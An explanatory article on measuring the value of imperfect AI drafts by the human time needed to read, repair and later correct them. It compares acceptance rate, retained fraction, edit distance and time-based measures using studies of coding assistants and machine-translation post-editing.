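# Measuring the value of imperfect AI drafts by the human effort needed to fix them

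## What a draft saves and what it costs

AI systems often produce work that is useful but not right, so a person has to finish it. A draft is any AI output that a person may use, repair or discard, such as a suggested line of code, a change to a program, an analysis or a section of a paper. Fix-up effort is the human work of making a draft acceptable, including reading and checking it. Researchers and software companies value imperfect drafts by tracking this effort through the suggestions people accept, the lines they keep, the edits they make or the minutes they spend.

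Take a programmer who would need 60 minutes to write a certain function by hand. The programmer spends 5 minutes describing it to a model, and the code that comes back fails its test, a short program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Reading the code takes 10 minutes and locates the fault. Repair takes 20. The function works after 35 minutes of human time instead of 60, so the failed draft saved 25 minutes. In general:

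> net saving = baseline time − (prompting + reading + repair + later correction)

Every term is human time, in minutes. The price of running the model belongs in a separate account.

### The terms of the equation

Baseline time is how long the same person would take, without the draft, to meet the finish standard, which is the agreed condition for counting the work as done. It varies from person to person. A specialist who could write the function in 15 minutes, and who spent the same 35 minutes on the draft, would lose 20. Baseline time is also the only term that cannot be measured directly, because someone who has finished a task with a draft cannot then do it afresh without one. Investigators therefore estimate it or time comparable tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software projects how long each change under review would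 have taken them to write from scratch. Timing unaided work is getting harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a marked increase in developers who decline to take part in the study because they do not want to work without AI.

When people are still willing to do a task both from scratch and from a draft, their times clearly show how much the draft's quality matters. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports times for writing audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. For easy videos, writing from scratch took about 38 minutes on average. Editing an ordinary AI draft took 30 minutes, saving about 8, and editing a draft from a better system took 14, saving about 24. Individual times varied widely, and they exclude any corrections made after the describer finished.

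Prompting time covers describing the task, supplying background and asking again. It also includes time a person spends idle while the model runs, but time spent on other work during the run is not counted at all. This distinction is hard to apply. Becker and colleagues, for example, consider their own time records unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once.

Reading a draft includes checking it, which is necessary even when nothing needs repair. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text of AI-drafted reports across 24 cases. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation offered is that a physician who is accountable for a report has to verify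 all of it. The study had only three raters and did not time their work, but its result fits the equation, in which a draft that needs few repairs may still save little time if reading takes most of the time.

Reading also limits how much faster a job can get. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes to complete an average task and 109 to review a finished attempt. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can get at most about 3.7 times faster (404/109), even if the drafts are perfect and arrive instantly. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said models complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster", a figure that counts only the model's time.

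Repair is the work needed after reading to bring the draft up to the finish standard, whether by editing, prompting again or redoing a part. Later correction is the work that arises after everyone has treated the job as done, and it often falls on someone else. Lijo illustrates later correction with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. At that point the second analyst has saved 84 minutes and the first 56, but if the two wrong figures later take up more than 28 minutes of anyone's time, the first analyst's approach saves more overall.

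Since only some drafts carry a hidden fault, estimates usually include later correction as an average, multiplying the extra faults per task by the time lost to each fault. In Lijo's example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks breaks even when each fault takes up 600 minutes (18 divided by 0.03). If the average is higher, the tool loses time overall, despite the minutes saved on the original tasks.

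More reading means less later correction, so there is a best amount of it. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at 5 minutes, ten minutes of reading catches about 86% of faults and twenty minutes about 98%. Another minute of reading pays as long as it avoids, on average, more than a minute of correction. Let q be the share of drafts with a fault, R the minutes to repair a fault found now, and c the minutes it costs if it slips through. The rule then gives a reading time of

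> V = κ · ln( q(c − R) / κ )

With R at 10 minutes, c at 600 and one draft in five faulty, the formula gives about 16 minutes. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, reading them is no longer worth the time. The formula assumes that each draft has at most one fault that matters and that the reader knows how often the model errs. A reader who overrates the model will check less, read faster and leave more faults to be dealt with later.

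Net saving can be negative. If the draft of the 60-minute function had been so confusing that the programmer gave up after reading it and wrote the function by hand, the net saving would have been 60 − (5 + 10 + 60) = −15 minutes. At GDPval's scale, an expert who reviews a draft and then redoes the task loses nearly two hours compared with one who never asked for a draft. Once someone has read a draft, the time spent on prompting and reading can't be recovered, so it makes sense to repair the draft if that will take less time than starting over. Anyone who judges that correctly loses at most the time spent on prompting and reading. Later correction has no such limit. For example, a fault that surfaces next month and takes 40 minutes to trace would turn the 25-minute saving into a 15-minute loss.

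### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

A test records whether a draft passes or fails, not how much time it saves. The opening draft scores zero although it saved 25 minutes. The tangled draft added 15 minutes of work, but it would get full marks if it happened to pass. Better tests would not solve this problem, because a score depends only on the draft and the test, while baseline time and repair time also depend on who does the work.

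In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) examined whether code that fails its tests can still be useful. They showed 49 experienced programmers short functions written by code models, each beside a correct solution, and asked how useful the model's version would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix. Programmers found one function, for counting even and odd numbers, useful even though it failed its tests because it lacked an absolute value. Of 213 samples that failed, 90 (42%) were rated at least "somewhat useful". Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with the estimated effort of repair (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with test results (0.62).

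Dibia and colleagues deliberately picked many tasks on which the test result and the similarity to the correct solution disagreed, so the 42% is not a general rate. Their programmers also judged the effort by eye, without repairing anything. All but 2 of the 77 samples that passed the tests were rated at least "somewhat useful", but the tasks were self-contained exercises. In large established projects, where a change also needs documentation and tests of its own, METR's *Research Update* estimated that changes that passed the tests took roughly 26 minutes to repair on average.

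A correct draft may fail an overly strict test because it solves the problem another way. OpenAI points out that tests from real software projects can be this strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. This may be uncommon where people have vetted the tests. When METR had reviewers look at failed changes for 27 problems from a vetted benchmark, they found valid work among the failures for only one problem.

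### Five measures

Some ways of recording what happens to a draft depend on how programmers share code. A project keeps its files and their full history in a repository, which is roughly a shared folder. A commit is a saved change to those files, recorded with its author and time. Someone who wants to change the project's common version opens a pull request, which the glossary of GitHub, a code-hosting service, describes as a proposed change that a repository's collaborators accept or reject. A maintainer manages the repository and often makes that decision. To merge is to apply the change to the common version. If the project were a jointly written paper, a commit would be a saved revision, a pull request would be a request to include it in the master copy, the maintainer would be the editor, and merging would be including it.

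| Measure | What it records | Unit | What it leaves out of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown | Percent | Every term; acceptance is a decision and has no duration |
| Retained fraction | Share of the draft still present at a stated later point, such as the commit | Percent of characters or lines | Baseline time, prompting, reading; the minutes spent on repair and later correction |
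| Edit distance | Smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version | Count of characters or words | Baseline time, prompting, reading, later correction; the minutes spent on repair |
| Time to fix | Active human time from receiving the draft to meeting the finish standard | Minutes | Baseline time, prompting, later correction |
| Time to merge | Calendar time from opening a pull request to merging it, waiting included | Hours or days | Baseline time, prompting, work before the request opens, later correction; reading and repair during review are mixed with waiting |

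For the 60-minute function, the five measures might be as follows. The programmer accepted the only suggestion, so the acceptance rate is 100%. If 45 of the draft's 50 lines reached the commit, the retained fraction is 90%. The edit distance might be 120 characters. Time to fix is 30 minutes, with 10 spent reading and 20 repairing. Time to merge is three days because the maintainer was travelling. Only time to fix can go directly into the equation, which also needs the 60 minutes of baseline time and the 5 minutes of prompting to give the saving of 25 minutes. The other four measures are easier to collect, often from logs the software already keeps, which is why people use them. Whether they rise and fall with the saving is an empirical question.

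### Drafts and the speed of research

The same subtraction matters for estimating how much AI speeds up research, especially AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that most of the available data are benchmark scores, and it is unclear how directly these translate into productivity in real work. They propose, among other remedies, recording how researchers divide their time and running randomised trials that compare humans and AI.

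Estimates of the overall effect are wide. The best-placed outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

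Asking staff how much time drafts save is a weak substitute for timing the work. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Minutes saved on particular drafts are a narrower measure, but another team can repeat the timing. Estimating the total saved over many drafts takes more than adding up those minutes.

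## Counting what is accepted and what survives

Acceptance rate dates from the early coding assistants, which worked like autocomplete. As the programmer typed, the assistant displayed a possible continuation in grey, which the programmer could insert with one keystroke. The editor logged each suggestion and each acceptance, so a company could divide the number accepted by the number shown. A programmer who sees 200 suggestions in a day and accepts 54 has an acceptance rate of 27%.

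### What counts as shown and what counts as accepted

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, analysed four weeks of usage logs from 2,047 users of GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants. The average user reached about 13,100 points in the code where a suggestion might have been appropriate, but Copilot showed only about 1,900 suggestions, of which the user accepted about 500. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions shown, but these acceptances covered only 4% of the opportunities.

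The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts, so an assistant can raise it by hiding more suggestions, without writing better code. Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30. If a filter had hidden 40 of the 70 rejected suggestions, the rate would have been 50% instead of 30%, with the same code accepted. The programmer would benefit a little from having 40 fewer bad suggestions to read, but how much depends on reading time, which the rate doesn't measure.

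Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained such a filter on about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Their data also suggest why acceptance rates are hard to compare between teams. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the previous week, while a suggestion's length and its similarity to the surrounding code made no meaningful difference. Two teams could therefore receive equally good drafts and report different rates because one accepts more readily. A high past rate may reflect habit, but it may also mean that the tool suits that developer's work.

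Acceptance rates vary even with the day of the week. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot's American users had an acceptance rate of 21.2% in weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, with the same model. A company that compares a month full of holidays with an ordinary one could mistake a change in working hours for a change in the tool.

The numerator also involves a choice, because suggestions differ in length. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, counted both accepted suggestions and accepted lines at a business-data company with about 400 developers. Over 26 days in late 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The average acceptance therefore added about 60% as many lines as the average suggestion contained (20/33). Either the developers preferred short suggestions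 or they took only part of the long ones. The published rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because Bakal and colleagues count a partly accepted suggestion as fully accepted.

The share of suggestions accepted can be higher or lower than the share of lines accepted. If an assistant offers one 20-line function and nine single-line completions, a programmer who takes three of the single lines accepts 30% of the suggestions but 10% of the lines. A programmer who takes only the function accepts 10% of the suggestions and 69% of the lines. Neither percentage is enough to tell who saved more time, since the function may need half an hour of repair and the single lines may have been quick to type anyway.

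A team's acceptance rate also depends on how one combines the individual rates. Bakal and colleagues define it as the average of the developers' own rates, which gives an occasional user as much weight as a heavy one. If one developer accepts 10 of 20 suggestions and another accepts 100 of 1,000, the average of their rates is 30%, but together they accepted only 11% of the suggestions.

### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

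Companies adopted acceptance rate largely because of a survey. Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, wanted to know which usage statistic best matched what users thought of Copilot. Their survey in early 2022 drew 2,631 responses, and they could match 2,047 of them to usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". They averaged the twelve ratings to get a score for perceived productivity.

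Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. Persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the code unchanged, had a correlation of only 0.06 when measured after 30 seconds and zero after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to do better, reasoning that a suggestion someone accepts and later deletes has wasted time twice.

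The choice of denominator explains part of this contrast. When Ziegler and colleagues divided the unchanged suggestions by all suggestions shown, rather than only those accepted, the correlation with perceived productivity was 0.21 at 30 seconds and 0.17 at ten minutes. That version of persistence also reflects whether users accepted the suggestions, which seems to account for most of the correlation. Once a user had accepted a suggestion, what happened to it later was almost unrelated to how productive that user felt.

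Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because a template to tinker with may help more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. Another possibility is that people notice when a suggestion appears and fits, but forget the small deletions that follow. A survey of impressions isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The study also cannot show that anyone finished sooner, because Ziegler and colleagues measured perceived productivity and did not time any work. They caution that maximising acceptance might please developers without shortening their tasks, and they cite an experiment in which participants liked Copilot but it had no measurable effect on completion time. The acceptance rate is a weak guide even to perception, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. The correlations may not hold for agents that write whole features,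 since Copilot in 2022 ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and completed short stretches of code.

Zoominfo nevertheless followed GitHub's recommendation to use acceptance rate as its measure of success, and Bakal and colleagues justify this by quoting the result about perceived productivity. Zoominfo's developers estimated that Copilot saved them around 20% of their time, but this figure is also based on impressions.

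A company that rewards a high acceptance rate gives its engineers a reason to raise it artificially. Ziegler and colleagues point out that an assistant could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. One acceptance would become two, while the number of rejections would hardly change because a user who dislikes the first half never sees the second. With 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, the rate would rise from 30% to 46% (60 out of 130) for the same code. They recommend acceptance rate for narrower uses, such as comparing small changes to a model when everything else stays fixed.

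### What happens after acceptance

Programmers often accept a suggestion before they have finished evaluating it, because code is easier to judge in place, where they can run it, and they can always delete it. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) studied what developers did after accepting edits from Transform Code, an internal Google tool. A developer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and then accepts or discards the proposed edit. In logs from early 2025, the most common next action after an acceptance was deleting something (32.9%), followed by typing (28.7%) and sending another request (11.9%).

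Nam and colleagues counted only actions that took place within ten minutes and in the same part of the code. Edits that developers accepted and left alone are therefore excluded, so the figures do not mean that developers altered 62% of the edits they accepted. A deletion could also be a single character, and a new request could be for the next task rather than a fix to the last one. The sample consisted of regular users, with at least 24 requests in the month. The logs do show that developers often do more work on the same lines after accepting an edit.

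Rejections are just as ambiguous. After discarding an edit, developers sent another request 24.3% of the time. If the second attempt succeeds, the acceptance rate across the two attempts is 50%, even though the first may have helped the developer write a clearer instruction.

Retained fraction is the share of the draft still present at a later checkpoint, so it reflects what happens after acceptance. Anyone who calculates it has to choose the checkpoint, the unit and the denominator. Ziegler and colleagues used several checkpoints and two standards of survival, so their data show how much the choices of checkpoint and unit matter. They classed a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance from the original was less than 33%.

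| Time since acceptance | Accepted suggestions unchanged | Accepted suggestions mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

For the average user, the survival rate of the same suggestions ranged from 46% to 86%, depending on when it was measured and how strictly. Between 30 seconds and ten minutes, the strict rate fell by 18 percentage points and the lenient rate by 10, which suggests that many of the later changes were small.

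An early checkpoint misses repairs that have not happened yet, while a late one also counts changes unrelated to the draft's quality, such as when a company cancels a product and deletes good code. The commit is a common compromise, although much of the correction happens after it.

The unit of counting matters most when edits are small and scattered. Suppose a programmer renames a variable that appears in 10 of a draft's 50 lines. A count of unchanged drafts gives zero, a count of unchanged lines gives 80%, and a count of unchanged characters might give 98%. The character count comes closest to the effort here, because renaming a variable takes seconds in a code editor. If the programmer had instead spent an hour finding one wrong digit, the character count would be the worst guide, because nearly every character would be unchanged.

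### How much agent code reaches a commit

Coding agents often edit files directly instead of offering each change for acceptance, so retention has largely replaced acceptance as the measure for them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected work sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs what their agents do and links it to their commits. The September 2026 release covers 589 users and 707 repositories. Of all the lines that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit.

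To calculate this, Baumann and colleagues replay every change an agent made to a file, in order, and label each line according to whether the agent wrote it or it was there before. They then look for the agent's lines in the committed version. The same procedure gives two rates with different denominators:

> coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced along the way
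>
> survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished

Unlike survival rate, coding efficiency counts the code that the agent itself replaced. Suppose an agent writes a 50-line function, the programmer objects to one part, and the agent rewrites 10 lines. The agent has produced 60 lines, of which 50 are still in the file. If the programmer deletes 5 and commits the other 45, coding efficiency is 75% (45/60) and survival rate is 90% (45/50). Survival rate measures how much of the finished draft the programmer kept. Coding efficiency also reflects false starts, which use computing time and often require another round of prompting.

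Across the September release, coding efficiency was 59.4% and survival rate 65.4%. Of every 100 lines that agents produced, about 59 went into commits, users deleted about 30, agents overwrote about 8, and users rewrote only about 3 by hand. Manual repair was therefore a small part of what happened to agent code, partly because users often ask the agent to do the repair. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user objects to it, so some of those 8 lines also took human effort, in reading and prompting.

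The first release, in April 2026, gave a lower coding efficiency of 44.3%, and that figure still circulates. According to an appendix to the newer version, the number of sessions more than tripled between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. The two figures therefore describe different mixtures of projects and agents. Baumann and colleagues do not work out how much each change contributed to the difference, and the agents may also have improved over the summer.

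One possible explanation is that vibe coding, Baumann and colleagues' term for sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, has higher retention and became more common. But based on the published rates, this shift would have raised the overall figure by only about 2 of the 15 points if each kind of session had kept its April rate. Most of the rise happened in collaborative sessions, where both the agent and the user wrote some of the committed code. Coding efficiency in those sessions rose from 38.2% to 55.9%.

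Both figures probably overestimate how much agent work people use. When a user gives up on a session and commits nothing, the log never reaches the dataset, so the worst failures are missing. Baumann and colleagues could match committed lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases, and they based the calculation on those cases. The users are early adopters who publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

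### When retention is all or nothing

Records of individual drafts suggest that an overall rate of 59.4% does not mean users typically keep three-fifths of a draft. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) used an extension to a popular code editor to assemble DECODE, a dataset of about 53,600 edits by 1,141 developers to 5,831 AI completions they had accepted. The extension saved the file whenever a developer paused, so Liang and colleagues could follow each completion from one edit to the next.

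Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. In 21% of cases, their first edit removed the completion. Liang and colleagues also calculated the share of each completion's original characters that remained at the end of the record. Many completions were almost intact, many were gone, and relatively few were in between. In 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was new text from the developer.

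The order of events is consistent with developers deciding quickly whether to keep a completion, then adapting it more slowly. Removals came 24 minutes after acceptance on average. Fixes to code quality, such as syntax errors, came at 28 minutes, and changes to what the code does came at 59. Some developers tried to fix a completion before removing it, so the time they spent on those edits produced nothing that remains in the file. Removal was more common after an attempt to adapt names and values to the project than after other kinds of edit.

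With results like these, the average retained fraction describes few actual drafts. Suppose ten drafts each replace 20 minutes of work by hand and each take 4 minutes to read. The user keeps six whole and deletes four, so the average retained fraction is 60%, although each draft is retained at either 100% or 0%. Ignoring prompting time, each kept draft saves 16 minutes and each deleted one loses 4, for a total saving of 80 minutes. Now suppose another tool writes ten drafts that take just as long to read, and the user replaces 40% of the text in each, which takes another 12 minutes per draft. The average is again 60%, but the total saving is only 40 minutes. If the replacements took 6 minutes per draft, the total saving would be 100 minutes.

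A team that reports retention would do better to give the shares of drafts kept almost whole, partly kept and deleted, because the three groups take different amounts of effort. The partly kept drafts are the ones people repair, while most of the effort on deleted drafts is the time spent reading them.

DECODE may exaggerate the split. To ensure they were still tracking the original completion, Liang and colleagues discarded later versions that had become too dissimilar, but they kept complete removals. A draft that a developer gradually rewrote could therefore drop out of the data while its last recorded version still looked mostly intact. The completions came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and they exclude suggestions that developers rejected at once. For those reasons, the 31% is not an estimate for current agents, which write more code at a time and can repair it on request.

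### Retention and time saved

Neither acceptance nor retention has a fixed relation to net saving, and a draft with lower retention can save more time. With the 60-minute function from the previous section, the programmer kept 45 of 50 lines and saved 25 minutes. Suppose instead that the draft uses a library function the programmer had never heard of. After the same 5 minutes of prompting and 10 of reading, the programmer deletes the whole draft and writes a shorter version around that library function in 15 minutes. The retained fraction is zero, but the net saving is 60 − (5 + 10 + 15) = 30 minutes, which is 5 minutes more than when the programmer kept most of the draft.

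How often deleted code helps in this way is unknown. Baumann and colleagues inspected 100 deletions of agent code to see whether it came back in another form. In 92 cases nothing like it appeared in the commit, in 4 it reappeared with few changes, and in 4 the committed code was somewhat similar. So their method seldom misses code that users moved or lightly rewrote. But because it only compares code, it would not detect that a user had learned from a draft that an approach does not work, or had finally understood what the old code was doing.

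Agents can also be useful without contributing any code. In 22.7% of sessions in the first release of SWE-chat, users wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent to explain existing code, look for bugs or manage the repository. A language model rating how well each session went scored these only slightly lower than the others. Baumann and colleagues exclude them from the retention figures because their commits contain no agent-written lines. A manager who used retention to measure value would therefore miss any effort the agent saved in these sessions.

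Kept code can be worth less than it appears because nobody has to read it before committing it. Suppose a share *f* of the lines in a set of drafts ought to go, and the user finds and deletes a share *s* of those. If the user keeps everything else, then

> retained fraction = 1 − f · s

Suppose a careful reader and a hurried reader each get a draft in which 40% of the lines are bad. The careful reader finds and removes 90% of the bad lines and retains 64% of the draft. The hurried reader finds and removes only 25% of them and retains 90%. The hurried reader's retention is higher because more bad lines remain: 30% of the original lines, compared with 4% for the careful reader. Retention therefore rises when a better model lowers *f*, the share of lines that are bad, but also when a less attentive user lowers *s*, the share of bad lines found. The rate alone does not show which of these happened.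 To find out, a team can have a second person check a random sample of committed drafts and count the bad lines that remain.

People can also keep most of a draft but read it slowly, as with the physicians who kept over 90% of their AI-drafted reports but did not clearly save time.

SWE-chat found that 65.0% of agent-produced lines reached the commit in vibe-coding sessions, against 55.9% in collaborative sessions, where users were more involved. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate may reflect output closer to what users wanted, or "lower user scrutiny". An automated security scan of the first release gives some support to the second explanation. It found 0.76 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.14 in collaborative ones.

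Low scrutiny is a plausible but unproven explanation for the extra retention. Vibe-coded commits also fixed more vulnerabilities per line, 0.52 against 0.08, so the sessions may simply have involved more security-related code. In the first release, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 39% of its turns, and the rate was similar however much of the code the agent wrote. But users can object to what a program does after only trying it out, without reading its code.

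Vibe coding sessions had higher retention than collaborative sessions but were slower, taking 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines compared with 5.5. Retention and session time therefore favor different ways of working.

These minutes do not measure human effort. They include the time the agent spends running, when the user may be doing something else. They leave out coding before or after the session, but the 100 lines include lines the user wrote, which makes collaborative sessions look faster than they were. Baumann and colleagues also removed every pause of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent did anything. Those pauses include coffee breaks, but also time the user spends carefully reading a long change before deciding whether to keep it.

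## Measuring the size of the edits

The retained fraction doesn't count what a user adds to a draft. If a programmer keeps all 50 lines of a function but has to write another 50 to make it work, the retained fraction is still 100%. Edit distance counts additions as well as removals, so it measures the change more fully. Translation researchers have studied for more than two decades how well such counts reflect the effort the edits took.

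### Counting edits by hand

The standard form of edit distance is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Suppose a draft has "form" where the writer meant "from". The distance is 2, because replacing the *o* with an *r* and the *r* with an *o* corrects the word, and no single edit would.

For longer texts, a program finds the minimum by filling in a table, with the draft's letters down the side and the final version's letters across the top. Each cell holds the distance between the draft up to that row's letter and the final version up to that column's letter.

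| | (nothing) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The program computes each cell from three neighbours:

> D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s ]

Moving down from the cell above means deleting a letter, and moving right from the cell on the left means inserting one. Moving diagonally adds no edits if the two letters match (s = 0) and one substitution if they differ (s = 1). The bottom right cell contains the edit distance between the two texts. Because the table has a cell for every pair of letters, comparing two texts takes about a hundred times as long when both are ten times as long.

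The minimum edit distance depends only on the two texts, not on the steps between them. A writer may spend ten minutes deleting a paragraph and retyping it exactly, and the distance will still be zero. Logs that save the intermediate versions, like those behind DECODE, can capture these reversed edits.

### Length and unit

Most studies divide the edit distance by the length of the text, because twenty edits are a light correction to a report but a heavy one to a sentence. Studies differ in which version's length they use. If an editor cuts a 100-word draft to 50 words, the 50 deletions are 50% of the draft's length but 100% of the final version's. Dividing by the length of the longer version keeps the result between 0 and 1. A rate is useful for comparing drafts, but estimating editing time also requires the number of edits, since changing 5% of a page is much less work than changing 5%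 of a book.

The choice of unit can matter even more. Suppose a programmer wants an existing block of 20 lines to run only under a certain condition. In Python, they would write `if ready:` above the block and indent each of its lines by four spaces.

| Unit | Edits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 90 | 80 spaces, the 9 characters of the new line and a line break |
| Tokens (words and symbols of the language), ignoring layout | 3 | `if`, `ready` and the colon |
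| Lines | 21 | 20 indented lines and 1 new one |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 2 | The condition and the variable it tests |

A syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another, comes closest to the programmer's own view of this change, which takes a few seconds. But comparing trees is slow. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) note in *Excision Score* that the running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and that the method works only on code that a parser accepts. Many drafts contain syntax errors, so comparing tokens is often more practical.

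### Comparing a translation with its own correction

Most research on edits and effort concerns post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation until it is acceptable. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) defined a measure for it called translation edit rate (TER). TER counts each word inserted, deleted or substituted as one edit. It also counts a shift, which moves a run of words to another place, as one edit.

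> TER = edits needed to match the closest reference / average number of words in the references

A reference is a translation that a person wrote independently. In one example, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine produced "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Matching the reference takes four edits: one shift ("this week"), two substitutions ("the Saudis" becomes "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion ("American"). The reference has 13 words, so TER is 4/13, or 31%. Without shifts, matching it would take six edits.

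Apart from the missing "American", the machine's sentence means the same as the reference. The other three edits are needed only because the reference is worded differently. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) avoids this problem by comparing the machine translation with its own corrected version:

> HTER = edits from the machine translation to its corrected version / number of reference words

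If an editor only inserts "American", the sentence has an HTER of 1/13, or 8%. Snover and colleagues divided by the length of the original references so that annotators could not lower the rate by writing long corrections. Many later studies divide by the length of the corrected version instead.

Two systems translated 100 Arabic sentences into English. The translations had an average TER of 49.6%, even with four references to choose from, and an average HTER of 33.5%. About a third of the edits counted in TER were therefore unnecessary for a fluent and accurate translation.

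In its original form, HTER measures a repair made with unusually few edits. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, and the annotators spent 3 to 7 minutes on each sentence. The repair with the fewest edits can take more work than one with many. Without an incentive to minimize edits, they say, annotators would have done whatever was easiest, such as copying in one of the reference translations, and the scores would have been much higher.

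### Three kinds of effort

*Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort* (Koponen, 2016) explains three kinds of effort that the translation researcher Hans Krings distinguished in 2001 and that the field still uses. Temporal effort is the time a correction takes. Technical effort is the physical work of making it, such as typing, deleting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking required to notice an error and plan the correction.

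The net-saving equation requires temporal effort, which includes time spent thinking and typing. Edit distance estimates only the technical effort that is visible in the final text. Researchers can't observe cognitive effort directly, so they infer it from signs such as pauses in typing or fixations (moments when a reader's eyes rest on one spot).

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how serious an error is. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give the example of a translation that recommends "Do buy this product" when the original warns against it. The error reverses the meaning, but the editor can fix it by adding "not".

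### How closely edits track time

Several teams, including Scarton and colleagues, have recorded both edits and time. Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) did so in *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort*, as did Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*. All three teams found that heavily edited sentences tend to take longer, but with many exceptions.

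| Study | Material | Editors | Correlation of edit rate with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorkens and colleagues | 80 segments, English to Brazilian Portuguese | 4 experienced translators | 0.52 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | 200 news sentences, English to Hindi | 9 professional translators | 0.54 |
| Scarton and colleagues | 1,047 segments, English to Spanish | 5 professional translators | 0.69 |

Scarton and colleagues probably got the highest correlation partly because they measured time in seconds per word. Moorkens and colleagues used seconds per segment, which also depends on the segment's length. Scarton and colleagues also averaged over their five editors, whose individual correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.71. Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in the ranking by time unexplained.

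Edit rate correlates most strongly with typing. Ahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 with keystrokes, compared with 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses. In the data of Moorkens and colleagues, time had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of eye fixations but only 0.52 with edits. The correlation with fixations is partly automatic, because someone who spends longer on a sentence will usually look at it more often.

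Comparing a draft with its own corrected version is much more informative than comparing it with an independent reference translation. In the study by Scarton and colleagues, HTER had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, while TER against independent references had a correlation of only 0.30. Keystrokes correlated more strongly than either, at 0.76, perhaps because they include edits that the translator later reversed.

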